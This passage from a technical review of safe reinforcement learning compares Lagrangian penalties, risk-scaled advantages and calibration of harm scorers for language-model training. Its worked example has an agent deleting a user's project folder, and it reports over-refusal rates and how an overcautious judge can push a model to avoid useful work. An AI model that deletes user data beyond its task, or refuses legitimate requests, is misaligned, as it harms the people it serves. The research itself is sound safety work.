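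The running sum can also grow too large when the limit is tight and the policy starts out unsafe. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) replaces it with a weighted average of recent excesses, which stays bounded. But the average falls to zero once the excess stays at zero, and λ falls with it. In the disk example, holding λ at 0.4 with K_P = K_I = 2 would require a permanent excess of 0.1, so the violation rate would settle at 20% instead of 10%.

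### Penalising cost before it reaches the limit

The ordinary rule reduces λ whenever the policy is under budget, even if its cost is rising quickly. If the disk agent's violation rate rises from 4% to 8% under a 10% budget, the rule with η = 2 lowers λ by 0.04. A derivative term with K_D = 5 would add 0.2 to λ. The *ADRC* paper states that λ should rise as cost approaches the limit and fall when cost is well below it.

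The derivative term is sensitive to noise in the batch averages. It counts increases but not decreases, so random fluctuations can only push λ upwards.

A simpler way to start early is to train with a lower budget than the operator allows, such as 8% instead of 10%. This works only if the policy responds to the tighter limit. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) tested PPO-Lagrangian with budgets of 15, 25 and 35 on its hardest simulated racing task, and the policy exceeded tighter budgets by more. The paper's own method, which uses a vision-language model to anticipate danger, came closest to combining high return with low cost on this task. The budget comparison used one random seed, so it is a reason for caution about lower budgets but doesn't establish a general result.

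### Tuned fixed weights and automatic updates

In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) measured how return and cost vary with the penalty weight λ. They trained PPO agents on four Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks, with 25 fixed values of λ per task and a cost budget of 25. They defined the best fixed λ as the value at which the average cost over ten seeds crossed the budget.

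The best penalty weight differed between tasks, and no clear rule predicted it. It rose with difficulty over the first three tasks but dropped on the hardest. Weights above the best one reduced the return.

The ordinary update rule matched the best fixed weight on the Circle1 and Goal1 tasks and earned a higher return on Button1 and Push1. Spoor and colleagues attribute the higher returns to the order in which the agent learned. λ started at 0.001, so the agent first learned to earn reward with almost no penalty and only later reduced its cost. The fixed weight made it cautious from the start. An automatic update can therefore be useful even when the best fixed weight is already known, provided that violations early in training do no damage.

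They also compared the ordinary rule with a controller that used only the proportional and integral terms. The table shows the best return within the budget and how often training exceeded the budget after first reaching it.

| Task | Ordinary rule | Proportional-integral control |
|---|---|---|
| Circle1 | 47.0; over budget 45% of the time | 47.8; 17% |
| Goal1 | 18.8; 47% | Never reached the budget |
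| Button1 | 5.2; 24% | 4.2; 27% |
| Push1 | 3.0; 21% | 3.6; 2% |

The controller made λ smoother on all four tasks but controlled the cost better on only two. Its settings may explain some of this, since K_P and K_I were both 0.0001, whereas the ordinary rule's step size was 0.035. A controller that changes λ slowly will look stable, but it may also build up too little penalty, as perhaps happened on Goal1. Spoor and colleagues tested only these settings.

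The four tasks are also quite similar, since all involve avoiding collisions. Return rose almost linearly with cost, which may be why the weight was so hard to choose. In the disk example, the trade-off between responses A and B is exactly linear, so the best policy switches abruptly at λ = 0.2.

### A fixed penalty above the limit

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* avoids the update problem by keeping λ fixed and penalising only the excess over the budget. It maximises:

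J_R − λ max(0, J_C − d)

For the disk agent's mixture of A and B, the penalized reward is 0.8 + 0.2p − λ max(0, p − 0.1), where p is the share of A. Above the 10% budget, each extra unit of p adds 0.2 in reward and subtracts λ in penalty. Any λ greater than 0.2 therefore puts the maximum at exactly p = 0.1. A squared penalty can't do this because it is almost flat just above the limit, so a small excess always increases the penalized reward.

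The operator then needs a weight that is large enough, which is easier to find than one that is exactly right. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* reports that cost could fail to converge when its fixed penalty factor was too small, but that the learning curves were almost identical above a certain size.

The disadvantage is that the penalty changes abruptly at the limit. The disk agent gets no safety signal at a violation rate of 9.9% and the full penalty at 10.1%, so noise in the batch average can switch the penalty on and off from one update to the next.

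*Certifiable Safe RLHF* shows that if rewards are at most R_max and λ is at least R_max/ε, the best policy for this penalised objective exceeds the budget by at most ε. That policy also earns at least as much reward as the best policy within the budget. The excess is bounded because a policy that exceeds the budget by more than ε has a penalty greater than R_max, which makes its total score negative. A policy within the budget has no penalty and scores at least zero, so the policy over the budget can't be the best. For rewards between 0 and 1, λ = 50 keeps the excess to at most 0.02.

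This proof needs rewards that are never negative, although the theorem only assumes that they lie between −R_max and R_max. If rewards can be as low as −1, a policy within the budget might also have a negative score, and the proof works only with λ = 100. The proof also assumes that some policy can meet the budget and that training finds the best policy, which PPO does not ensure. J_C is the average score from a learned cost model, so the guarantee does not cover harm that the model misses. In practice, the paper chooses λ by experiment and does not calculate R_max.

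#### Learning the cost from absolute labels

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* also replaces Safe RLHF's cost model, which learns from both rankings and safety labels. The new model is a seven-billion-parameter language model with a classifier on top. It learns from 2,500 prompt-response pairs, each labelled safe or unsafe, and outputs a probability of harm.

The argument for dropping the rankings is that K responses to a prompt give K safety labels but K(K − 1)/2 comparisons. The comparisons could outweigh the labels and push a safe response's cost above zero just because another response is safer. In the paper's example, the safer response's cost is fixed at −0.9, and five responses are enough to raise the other safe response's cost to about +0.1.

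Safe RLHF's loss differs from this because it includes a label term for each of the two responses in every comparison. If the response in the same example has as many label terms as comparisons, its cost becomes −0.45, which correctly classifies it as safe.

The experimental case for absolute labels is stronger. On 1,000 examples from Safe RLHF's test data, the older cost model flagged all 534 unsafe responses but also flagged 422 of the 466 safe ones. The new model, trained on Safe RLHF's training data for this comparison, flagged 526 of the unsafe responses and only 22 of the safe ones. The older model's result is surprisingly poor, since Dai and colleagues reported 96% accuracy for their first-round cost model. A different version or threshold might explain part of the gap.

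People then judged the responses of policies trained with each combination of cost model and penalty:

| Cost model | Penalty | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adaptive λ | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed, above the limit only | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| Absolute labels | Adaptive λ | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| Absolute labels | Fixed, above the limit only | 93.6% | 90.3% |

The cost model alone raised safety by 11 percentage points and the penalty alone by 6, but together they raised it by almost 30. The evaluation prompts came from the same curated dataset as the cost model's training examples, which probably favoured the new model. The advantage was smaller when people directly compared responses to 1,172 prompts. They preferred the new method to Safe RLHF about 59% of the time for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness.

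The fixed weight still needs tuning. At λ = 30, the cost model rated every response safe, but helpfulness fell substantially. When λ varied between 3 and 10, many responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around safety training, remained unsafe. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* attributes these unsafe responses to the instability of adaptive multipliers, but the weights were also three to ten times smaller, so the comparison can't show whether the instability or the smaller weights were responsible.

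### When the scorer gets the rate wrong

Every method so far compares an average cost with a budget, so an error in that average changes how much harm the policy is allowed to do. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) found that, in simulated control, the agent could not learn a safe policy when the λ update used an average from a biased cost critic. The paper used the cost measured in each episode instead.

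With language models, there is often no direct measurement to use instead, so a scoring model has to estimate whether a response is harmful. Han points out that such a model can rank responses well while getting the overall rate of harm wrong. Suppose it gives three responses harm probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, with a mean of 0.53. Cubing them gives 0.73, 0.13 and 0.01, which keeps the order but lowers the mean to 0.29.

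Let h be the true rate of harm and b the scorer's bias, so that its mean score is h + b. The update rule compares h + b with d. If λ has an upper cap, it can come to rest in three ways:

- λ settles between zero and the cap when h + b = d. The true rate is then d − b. With a budget of 10%, a bias of +0.03 gives 7% harm and a bias of −0.05 gives 15%.
- λ stays at zero when h + b is at or below d. If the policy does harm 12% of the time and the bias is −0.05, the scorer reports 7% and the penalty switches off.
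- λ sticks at its cap when h + b is still at or above d there. With a bias of +0.16, meeting a 10% budget would require a true rate of −6%, so λ keeps rising until it reaches the cap.

Han tested this on the two-billion-parameter vision-language model described earlier. Training used two budgets of 10%, one for helping with harmful requests and one for refusing legitimate ones, each with its own multiplier. Each of the 80 updates used eight prompts, with four responses per prompt. The harmful training prompts were ones the starting model helped with only some of the time, because GRPO gets no training signal from a group of responses that all have the same outcome. A separate language model then judged the policy's answers to 1,037 new adversarial prompts.

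One of the scorers, an unmodified four-billion-parameter language model, estimated the refusal rate on legitimate requests at 18% when the labelled rate was 2%. As predicted, the refusal multiplier kept rising, reaching between 1.5 and 3.0 by the end of training. This put the policy under strong pressure not to refuse, which conflicted with the harm budget.

#### Correcting the average

Han corrected the scores with an isotonic map, a step function that never reverses the order of two scores. Han fitted the map to labelled training responses, and it reduced the bias to about 0.01. Han used the corrected scores only for the penalty and the λ update, and kept the raw scores for the ordinary reward, because a step function gives many different responses the same value and so can't show which is better. Applying the map to the reward as well raised harm from 5.7% to 7.0% with another scorer.

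The table shows how often the trained policies helped with harmful requests, for four ways of calculating the advantage. The figures are averages over three random seeds, except in the second row.

| Advantage | No budget | Raw budget | Calibrated budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combine, then standardise within the group | 8.9% | – | 10.2% |
| Combine, then standardise over the batch (one seed) | 8.3% | 7.7% | 7.5% |
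| Combine without standardising | 13.1% | 11.9% | 6.1% |
| Standardise within the group, then combine | 8.9% | 7.6% | 4.8% |

In the first row, λ cancels out of the advantages, so calibration can't help. Standardising over the batch keeps λ in principle, but a larger λ also increases the standard deviation that divides all the advantages, which weakens the signal from legitimate requests. λ does take effect in the last two methods, and both work much better once the scores are calibrated. Standardising first gives the lowest harm but moves the policy about twice as far from the starting model.

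The improvement also appeared on HADES, a set of image-based attacks not used in training. Harm fell from 28.9% without a budget to 23.6% with the raw budget and 12.8% with the calibrated one.

Two simpler repairs reduced harm less than calibration did. Without standardising, removing the refusal budget gave 9.1% harm over three seeds, compared with 6.1% for calibration. In one seed, raising the refusal budget to 26% to allow for the bias gave 9.5% harm, compared with 7.1% for calibration.

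#### Distorted scores and different budgets

Han tested the three end states more directly with Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that gives probabilities for yes-or-no questions. Han distorted Jev's scores without changing their order, and again used the distorted scores only in the penalty and the λ update. Each distortion produced the predicted state in all three seeds.

| Scores used | What λ did | Harm |
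|---|---|---|
| Raised to the power 0.3, so too high | Both multipliers reached the cap of 10 | 7.1% |
| Unchanged | Settled | 7.5% |
| Calibrated | Settled | 5.8% |
| Cubed, so too low | Both multipliers ended at zero | 12.2% |

The policy with λ at its cap looks acceptable, but the cap determined how much harm the policy did, so a different cap could have given a different result. With cubed scores, using a budget was no better than using no budget, which gave 11.0%.

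Lowering the budget reduced the harm rate, as intended. In one seed with unchanged Jev scores, budgets of 20%, 10% and 5% gave harm rates of 12.0%, 7.6% and 6.5%. Under the 20% budget, λ rose to 0.98 and returned to zero once the policy complied. Under the 5% budget, λ was still rising when training ended, but it settled in a longer run of 120 updates.

The fixed weights mentioned earlier, 2 and 1.42, were the highest and final values of λ in the adaptive run with the 10% budget. Only the weight of 2 worked about as well as the budget. An operator would therefore have needed the adaptive run to find a good fixed weight, and would have had to know to use the highest λ rather than the final one.

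#### How far the results go

Lower harm came with somewhat more over-refusal. On 100 held-out legitimate requests, the refusal rate rose from 1.3% under ordinary GRPO to 4.0% with the calibrated budget. The size of this increase is uncertain because it amounts to only about three more refusals per hundred. On a broader set of 400 legitimate requests, refusals stayed at or below 2%. Instructing the starting model to decline harmful requests, without any training, gave 5.0% harm but made it refuse 25% of the 100 legitimate requests.

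The measured harm rates depend on the judge. The main judge, which also supplied the labels for calibration, read only text. It measured a harm rate of 7.1% for a calibrated policy, while a judge that could see the images measured 12.6%, which is above the 10% budget. Calibration reduced measured harm under both judges, and a human annotator who labelled 200 responses agreed more closely with the text judge. Calibrating with labels from a different language model gave a similar harm rate, 6.6% instead of 6.1%.

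The policy was small and trained only briefly. Han also tried an eight-billion-parameter model that already met the budget. The calibrated penalty correctly stayed off, while the raw version raised harm from 3.7% to 4.7%. This is a useful check against false alarms, but it doesn't show that the method can make a larger unsafe model meet the budget.

### Diagnosing problems from λ

If the penalty weight λ stays at its cap, it can mean that this policy cannot meet the budget, that the scorer overstates the cost, or that the cap is too low. Labelling a few hundred responses separates the first two explanations. If the labelled rate is within the budget, the scorer is overstating the cost. To choose the cap, *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains with a series of fixed weights from 0.3 to 1,000 and takes the largest weight up to which the return stays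 above 75% of the return without a penalty. On the paper's training tasks, λ then peaked on average at 25% to 46% of the cap, so the cap rarely decided the outcome. In one car-navigation task, no weight met the 75% threshold, so the paper used the smallest.

λ can be zero either because the policy comfortably meets its budget or because the scorer misses most of the harm. The training curves look the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires labels from outside the training loop.

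Oscillation usually means λ is changing too fast for the policy to keep up. A smaller step size or a proportional term can help. Averaging the cost over several batches reduces noise, but too much averaging makes λ respond late and can worsen overshoot.

If λ keeps rising while behaviour stays the same, it may not be affecting the policy update. A quick test is to calculate the advantages for one batch with λ = 1 and again with λ = 10. If they are identical, normalisation has cancelled λ. All the responses to each prompt may also have the same cost, so there is no safer response to reinforce. Two constraints can also work against each other. In one of Han's uncalibrated runs, the multipliers for harm and refusal reached 3.1 and 2.8, yet harm was 12.7%, compared with 13.3% without a budget.

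## Scaling the advantage by risk

A Lagrangian method subtracts a weighted cost from the reward. Other methods estimate how risky each response is and adjust its advantage A directly. The update is still the policy gradient A ∇ log π, but these methods multiply A by a number, set it to zero (masking) or replace it with a constant, depending on the risk. Most have no Lagrange multiplier that could overshoot or cancel out, but they have other problems, which appear even in a group of four responses.

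### Why a smaller advantage is not a penalty

Suppose the disk agent's fourth response is E instead of D. E deletes a folder of old photos and frees as little space as D, so the four advantages are still +0.4, +0.2, −0.2 and −0.4. A risk model assigns a risk of 0.9 to A and E, the two responses that delete folders, and 0 to B and C. The table compares several rules with the Lagrangian method, which uses a cost of 1 for A and E.

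| Rule | A: useful, unsafe | B: useful, safe | C: less useful, safe | E: useless, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety rule | +0.4 | +0.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Subtract the cost advantage, λ = 1 | −0.1 | +0.7 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Multiply by 1 − risk | +0.04 | +0.2 | −0.2 | −0.04 |
| Mask if risk is above 0.5 | 0 | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Multiply positive advantages by 1 − risk and negative ones by 1 + risk | +0.04 | +0.2 | −0.2 | −0.76 |
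| Replace with −1 if risk is above 0.5 | −1 | +0.2 | −0.2 | −1 |

Multiplying an advantage by 1 − risk can't change its sign. Response A still gets +0.04, so the update makes deleting the project folder more likely. Response E, the worst of the four, goes from −0.4 to −0.04, so the update barely reduces its probability.

Longer training doesn't solve this. Suppose the agent no longer picks C or E and picks A and B equally often. The average reward is then 0.9, so A has an advantage of +0.1 and B has −0.1. Scaling changes these to +0.01 and −0.1. The update lowers B's probability, which raises A's. In a simple policy with one adjustable score per response, A's probability grows at this point about 55% as fast as it would without scaling, but the agent still ends up deleting the folder every time.

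Masking has the same flaw. A's advantage is zero, but B's is still −0.1, so A gains the probability that B loses. This happens because the baseline includes A's reward. If the baseline averages only the safe responses' rewards, B's advantage is zero and the drift stops.

The asymmetric rule, which shrinks positive advantages and enlarges negative ones, works for E but leaves A at +0.04, so the update still encourages A. Replacing the advantage with −1 discourages both, but it treats A, a useful response that went too far, the same as E, which did only damage. If every response in a group is unsafe, they all get −1, and their advantages don't show which was least bad. The constant also has to be low enough, because at −0.1 the update would discourage C, which is harmless, more than A.

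### Scaling the reward instead

Scaling the reward before computing the baseline often removes the sign problem. Multiplying the four rewards by 1 − risk gives 0.1, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.02, with an average of 0.33. The advantages are then −0.23, +0.47, +0.07 and −0.31, so the update discourages both unsafe responses, but by different amounts.

*SCPO* (Mhamed and Gu, 2023) uses this approach for simulated robots. A safety critic predicts the probability that the whole trajectory stays within a limit on total cost, and the method multiplies the reward by that probability. The policy also receives the cost accumulated so far as an input. Without it, an agent allowed to enter a hazardous area five times couldn't tell its fifth visit from its sixth, which would exceed the limit.

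Multiplying an action's return by P, its probability of staying within the limit, fails when the unsafe reward is large enough. In one of the paper's examples, one action breaks the limit half the time and the other never does. The reported advantages imply returns of 200 and 20, respectively. Scaling halves the risky action's return to 100, which still leaves it with an advantage of +40. The paper's remedy is to multiply by Pᵏ instead. At k = 4, the risky action's return falls to 200 × 0.5⁴ = 12.5, below the safe action's 20, and its advantage becomes −3.75.

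The power k therefore determines how much risk a reward can justify. For the disk agent, A's scaled reward falls below B's once A's risk exceeds 20% at k = 1, or about 5% at k = 4. These thresholds also depend on where the reward scale starts. The method needs non-negative rewards, so Mhamed and Gu add a constant where necessary. Adding 1 to every reward in the disk example would lower the k = 1 threshold from 20% to 10%, although it would not change ordinary advantages.

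A high k is stricter but can remove the training signal. In another of Mhamed and Gu's examples, even the safer of two actions stays within the limit only 70% of the time. At k = 8 the two actions have advantages of about ±0.2, and both approach zero as k grows further. Mhamed and Gu therefore also subtract β(1 − Pᵏ)c, where c is the cost and β is a fixed weight. If every trajectory breaks the limit, P is zero and the objective reduces to minimising cost. The extra term also distinguishes between actions that are equally likely to break the limit but do different amounts of damage.

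They tested the method on four simulated tasks with four random seeds and compared it with CPO, a Lagrangian version of trust region policy optimization and two other methods. In their learning curves, cost fell below the limit sooner than with the other methods. Final returns were similar on most tasks and clearly higher on one, in which a ball gathers objects.

### A weight that turns negative

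Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, multiply each step's reward by a weight that can go below zero:

weight = (1 − b^(C − d)) / (1 − b^(−d))

C is the cost so far in the episode plus the future cost that a critic predicts, d is the limit, and b controls how sharply the weight falls. With their settings of b = 3 and d = 25, the weight changes as follows:

| Expected total cost | 0 | 20 | 24 | 25 | 26 | 30 |
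|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the reward | 1 | 0.996 | 0.67 | 0 | −2 | −242 |

The reward stays almost unchanged until the episode is close to its limit, and beyond the limit it becomes a rapidly growing penalty. This works because the weight can go below zero, unlike 1 − risk, but a negative weight also turns a negative reward into a positive one. If a robot that has exceeded its limit moves away from the goal and gets a reward of −0.01, a weight of −2 makes that +0.02. Zhang and Guo describe the penalty only for positive rewards, so anyone using the formula where rewards can be negative should shift the rewards or treat negative ones separately.

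The weight depends on the critic, and the critic's prediction depends on what the policy does next. Zhang and Guo add a second term to the policy gradient to account for this. Without the term, reward rose more slowly and varied more between runs on the two tasks where they tested it. They also lower the limit from 50 to 25 over the first 50 training rounds, so that an inaccurate early critic doesn't suppress exploration. On the harder of the two tasks, starting at 25 gave much lower rewards.

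Zhang and Guo compared this kind of scaling with PPO-Lagrangian on six Safety Gym navigation and pushing tasks, with three runs each. Both methods kept the average cost near the limit of 25, and their method earned more reward on all six tasks. CPO and ordinary PPO went well over the limit. These results are encouraging, but they are learning curves from few runs, and PPO-Lagrangian can be sensitive to its step size and starting multiplier. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the weighting, because the new method had the relaxed early limit and PPO-Lagrangian did not.

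Both this method and Mhamed and Gu's still need a learned safety critic, so they share the weaknesses of cost critics. Zhang and Guo penalise large predictions to stop the critic from overestimating future cost, whereas the conservative critic described earlier overestimates on purpose. The penalty makes training steadier, but if the critic predicts five violations too few, an episode heading for a total of 29 is estimated at 24 and keeps two-thirds of its reward. The error matters less late in the episode, when more of C is measured rather than predicted.

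### Replacing the advantage of an unsafe conversation

Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, use the replacement rule to train a language model that talks to people with dementia. A typical task is to persuade a patient to take medication that the patient wrongly believes they have already taken. The model practises with a simulated patient. For each scenario it produces ten conversations of up to ten turns, and a larger language model marks each one as safe (c = 0) or unsafe (c = 1). A conversation is unsafe if, for example, the caregiver permits something dangerous or uses coercion that upsets the patient further. The advantage is:

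A = (1 − c) A_perf − 16c

A_perf combines five measures of performance. Three cover the whole conversation: progress on the care task, respectful treatment and the patient's state at the end. The other two record how much each turn reduced the patient's distress and resistance. The T²-GRPO method ranks the conversations on each measure and rescales the ranks from −1 to 1. A_perf therefore lies between −5 and 5, so an advantage of −16 is lower than that of any safe conversation.

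Song and colleagues added the rule to four versions of the training method, starting from GDPO. A different language model judged the results on 200 new scenarios, with ten conversations for each.

| Training method | Violations without the rule | Violations with it | Care quality without it | Care quality with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 7.6% | 2.8% | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| With ranks | 7.4% | 2.4% | 0.77 | 0.76 |
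| With turn-level scores | 7.1% | 2.2% | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| With both | 6.8% | 2.1% | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The rule cut violations by about two-thirds each time. Care quality fell slightly in the two versions without turn-level scores and did not fall in the other two. These are the most direct results for any method in this section, because each pair differs only in the rule. They don't show that replacing the advantage works better than subtracting a cost. Song and colleagues' PPO baseline subtracted a penalty and had 12.3% violations, but the penalty was only 5 points, while the three conversation-level scores could add up to 20. Song and colleagues did not test an adaptive multiplier.

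The rule gives −16 to every turn of an unsafe conversation. If a caregiver speaks well for nine turns and then lets the patient go out alone at night, the update discourages all ten turns equally. A cost critic could assign more of the penalty to the unsafe turn.

The constant also determines how the policy treats behaviour that is only sometimes unsafe. If a way of speaking has a performance advantage of +3 and the judge marks it unsafe with probability p, its average advantage is 3(1 − p) − 16p, which is negative once p exceeds 16%. For an advantage of +1, the threshold is 6%. With a constant of 8, the two thresholds would be 27% and 11%. The judge's false alarms count towards p, so an overcautious judge can train the model to avoid useful behaviour. The constant therefore sets how heavily harm is weighted against performance, much as a fixed λ does.

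### Penalising uneven scores

A response can also be risky in the sense that it scores well overall but very badly on one measure. Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, target this kind of risk. Like GDPO, their method normalises each score within the group. It then replaces the mean of the M normalised scores Zⱼ with a soft minimum:

A = −(1/k) ln[(1/M) Σⱼ exp(−kZⱼ)]

This approaches the mean score as k approaches zero, and the lowest score as k becomes very large. For small k, it is approximately the mean of the scores minus k/2 times their variance, which is why the method counts as variance-penalised.

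The table applies this to the original disk group, with D. The usefulness score is the normalised reward, and the safety score is the negative of the normalised cost.

| Response | Usefulness | Safety | Mean | Soft minimum, k = 1 | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: also deletes the project folder | 1.26 | −1.73 | −0.23 | −1.09 | −1.73 |
| B: caches and temporary files | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
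| C: trash only | −0.63 | 0.58 | −0.03 | −0.20 | −0.63 |
| D: a few old logs | −1.26 | 0.58 | −0.34 | −0.72 | −1.26 |

With the mean, the update discourages D more than A, because A's usefulness makes up for much of its harm. The soft minimum reverses this order, but it also doubles the penalty on the harmless D, because the formula treats a low usefulness score exactly like a low safety score. An operator who wants safety to count for more has to multiply the safety score by a weight after normalising, since normalising cancels any weight applied earlier.

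The scores are also relative to the group. If all four responses deleted the project folder, their safety scores would all be zero, and A would get +0.44 for being the most useful. The replacement rule would give all four the same negative advantage.

Montero and colleagues also tested a version that subtracts the variance explicitly, as mean − β × variance. Its result can fall when one of the scores rises, which never happens with the soft minimum. With β = 1, a response that scores −1 on safety and 0 on usefulness gets −0.75. If its usefulness rises to 1, it gets −1, because the two scores are now further apart.

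The main experiment trained language models of three sizes to answer medical questions. Another language model marked each answer on 5 to 17 yes-or-no criteria, each scored separately. The table shows results, averaged over five random seeds, on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health questions with detailed marking schemes. Each cell gives the best score during training, followed by the final score.

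| Method | 3 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO (mean) | 0.178; 0.111 | 0.192; 0.022 | 0.207; 0.042 |
| Soft minimum | 0.180; 0.154 | 0.214; 0.152 | 0.254; 0.217 |
| Lowest score only | 0.180; 0.136 | 0.190; 0.041 | 0.243; 0.157 |
| Mean minus variance | 0.172; 0.023 | 0.215; 0.160 | 0.222; 0.153 |
| GRPO with one overall score | 0.167; 0.072 | 0.196; 0.160 | 0.242; 0.143 |

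The soft minimum did better than GDPO at every size, most clearly at the end of training, when GDPO's scores had collapsed. At the two larger sizes, the soft minimum's lead over GRPO with a single overall score was smaller, and at 7 billion parameters GRPO finished slightly ahead. The best scores are somewhat inflated for every method because Montero and colleagues chose the best checkpoint on HealthBench itself.

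The result depends heavily on k. In single runs of the 7-billion-parameter model, raising k from 0.5 to 2 during training gave a final score of 0.204, but raising it from 1 to 2 gave 0.000. A noisy judge could also cause problems, because the method concentrates on whatever scores lowest. When Montero and colleagues made one criterion's labels completely random, its weight rose to 1.2 times an equal share with the soft minimum and to 2.1 times when only the lowest score was used. HealthBench scores hardly changed in either case.

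The experiments don't measure a violation rate, and most of the criteria concern the quality of medical answers. The results support using the soft minimum to stop a policy from neglecting one objective among many, but they give no direct evidence that it would keep a harm below a limit. Montero and colleagues leave comparisons with constrained methods to future work.

### Risk at every token

Some researchers make the advantage risk-averse by changing the value function used to compute it. Normally the value of a partial response is the average value over the possible next tokens. A *nested risk measure* replaces this average at every token with a more pessimistic summary, such as conditional value at risk, which is the average of the worst outcomes. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (2025) derives a risk-aware advantage this way for ordinary preference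 training. *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to separate objectives for helpfulness and safety.

Nesting the risk measure compounds its pessimism at each step. Suppose each token has a 0.1% chance of making the response permanently harmful. If the value at each step is computed from only the worst 10% of outcomes, that chance counts as 1%. Over 100 tokens, the real probability of harm is about 10%, but the nested value is 63%. Over 500 tokens, the figures are 39% and 99%. The nested measure is therefore sensitive to small risks, but for long responses its values can approach the maximum and differ little from one response to another.

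In practice, Zhang and colleagues don't compute advantages from rollouts. They use a form of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of responses without a reward model. Training has two stages:

1. The model learns from pairs in which people marked the more helpful response.
2. The helpful model then learns from pairs in which people marked the more harmless response. An extra term in the loss measures, token by token, how far the new model has moved from the helpful one, and applies the risk measure to that movement.

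The method therefore needs neither a cost critic nor a multiplier that changes during training. One version uses a fixed, deliberately large safety weight in the second stage, then averages the parameters of the helpful model and the safe one. The operator chooses the mixture, for example 30% helpful model and 70% safe model.

Zhang and colleagues report high helpfulness, strong safety and far fewer rare but severe harmful responses. But their main safety test for single responses has only 83 prompts, which is few for a claim about rare harm. If 1% of responses are severely harmful, there is a 43% chance that 83 responses include none.

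The word "risk" in a title doesn't always refer to safety. *RiskPO*, for example, uses risk measures to direct training towards difficult reasoning problems.

### Setting the strength without a budget

The methods differ in where the risk estimate comes from and in what the operator can adjust:

| Method | Source of the risk estimate | Main settings | Cost limit used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
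| Mhamed and Gu | Safety critic | Power k, cost weight β | For each trajectory |
| Zhang and Guo | Cost critic | Base b | For each episode |
| Song and colleagues | Language-model judge | Constant of 16 | None |
| Montero and colleagues | The normalised scores | Soft-minimum setting k | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | Safety preferences and drift from the helpful model | Risk level, safety weight, mixture | None in the version with fixed weights |

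Without a budget, the operator can't specify a violation rate, such as 5%. They have to choose a setting, train the policy, measure its violation rate and try again. One training run of Song and colleagues' method takes about 3.3 hours on 16 GPUs, so trying five settings with three seeds each would take about two days. A setting that works may stop working when the tasks, the reward scale or the judge changes.

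The two methods with a limit are only a partial exception, because they compare a predicted cost with the limit but don't strengthen the penalty when the measured average cost stays too high. Zhang and Guo found that a larger b kept cost within the limit better but slightly reduced reward, so even their method needs some trial and error to set b.

The missing budget matters less for a harm with no acceptable rate. The replacement rule keeps discouraging unsafe conversations however rare they become, so it behaves like a limit of zero. The dementia experiment still had 2.1% violations when training ended, but nothing in the method would have prevented a lower rate.

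An operator who wants a budget could raise the constant while the measured violation rate is over budget and lower it afterwards. The constant should stay above zero, because at zero unsafe responses would be masked and could gain probability again. RePO, described earlier, is close to this design, but its penalty never decreases.

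## Adding small supervised safety losses

With a penalty or a risk-scaled advantage, the policy has to produce a harmful response before training can discourage it. Supervised learning doesn't have to wait for that. If people have labelled responses as safe or unsafe, or corrected the unsafe ones, training can use those examples directly, without predicting future cost. Developers use the labels in three ways:

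- During reinforcement learning, an extra term makes a known safe response y more likely. The loss becomes L_RL − κ log π(y | x), where L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, x is the prompt and κ is the strength of the extra term. For a robot whose actions are numbers, the term is κ‖a − a_safe‖², the squared distance between the policy's action and a safe one.
- A small classifier learns to recognise harm from a model's outputs or internal states. With a label z of 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, it minimises −z log p − (1 − z) log(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of harm. Training then uses p as a cost or a weight.
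- Before reinforcement learning starts, the model trains on safe examples alone, minimising −log π(y | x).

### Imitating a safe response

Suppose the disk agent's training adds an imitation term for response B, which clears only the caches and temporary files. The agent still picks each of its four responses a quarter of the time, and the policy has one adjustable score per response. Reward alone raises A's score by 0.10 and B's by 0.05, in units of the step size. Adding the imitation term with κ = 0.1 changes these increases to 0.075 and 0.125. B's score now rises more than A's, but the update still makes deleting the project folder more likely. At this stage, A's probability falls only if κ exceeds 0.4.

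In the long run, a smaller κ is enough. For κ below 0.2, the policy that maximises expected reward plus κ log π(B) picks A with probability 1 − 5κ. It deletes the folder half the time at κ = 0.1, 10% of the time at κ = 0.18, and never from κ = 0.2 upwards. The imitation term is easier to adjust than a fixed penalty, under which the policy switches from always deleting the folder to never deleting it at a single weight. But to hit a 10% budget, the operator would have to know that A earns 0.2 more than B, or adjust κ during training as with λ.

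The term also lowers the scores of C and D, which are harmless, because an imitation loss favours the example over every alternative, harmful or not.

### Corrected actions and the edge of the safe set

A safety filter can automatically supply the examples for a supervised safety loss. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) studied filters that replace each unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Because the filter prevents violations both during and after training, they compared how much reward the policy learns to earn with the filter in place.

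Learning is difficult because the filter replaces many unsafe actions with the same safe one. Suppose an action is a single number, actions up to 1.0 are safe, and the best action is 0.6. If the policy outputs 1.5, the filter executes 1.0 instead. It would do the same for 1.4 or 1.6, so a small change in the output doesn't affect the reward, and the reward gradient passed back through the filter is zero.

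The *per-sample loss* adds a penalty of w‖u − Φ(u)‖², where u is the policy's action, Φ(u) is the corrected action and w is a weight. The update then moves u in the direction

J(u)ᵀ ∇Q(Φ(u)) − 2w(u − Φ(u))

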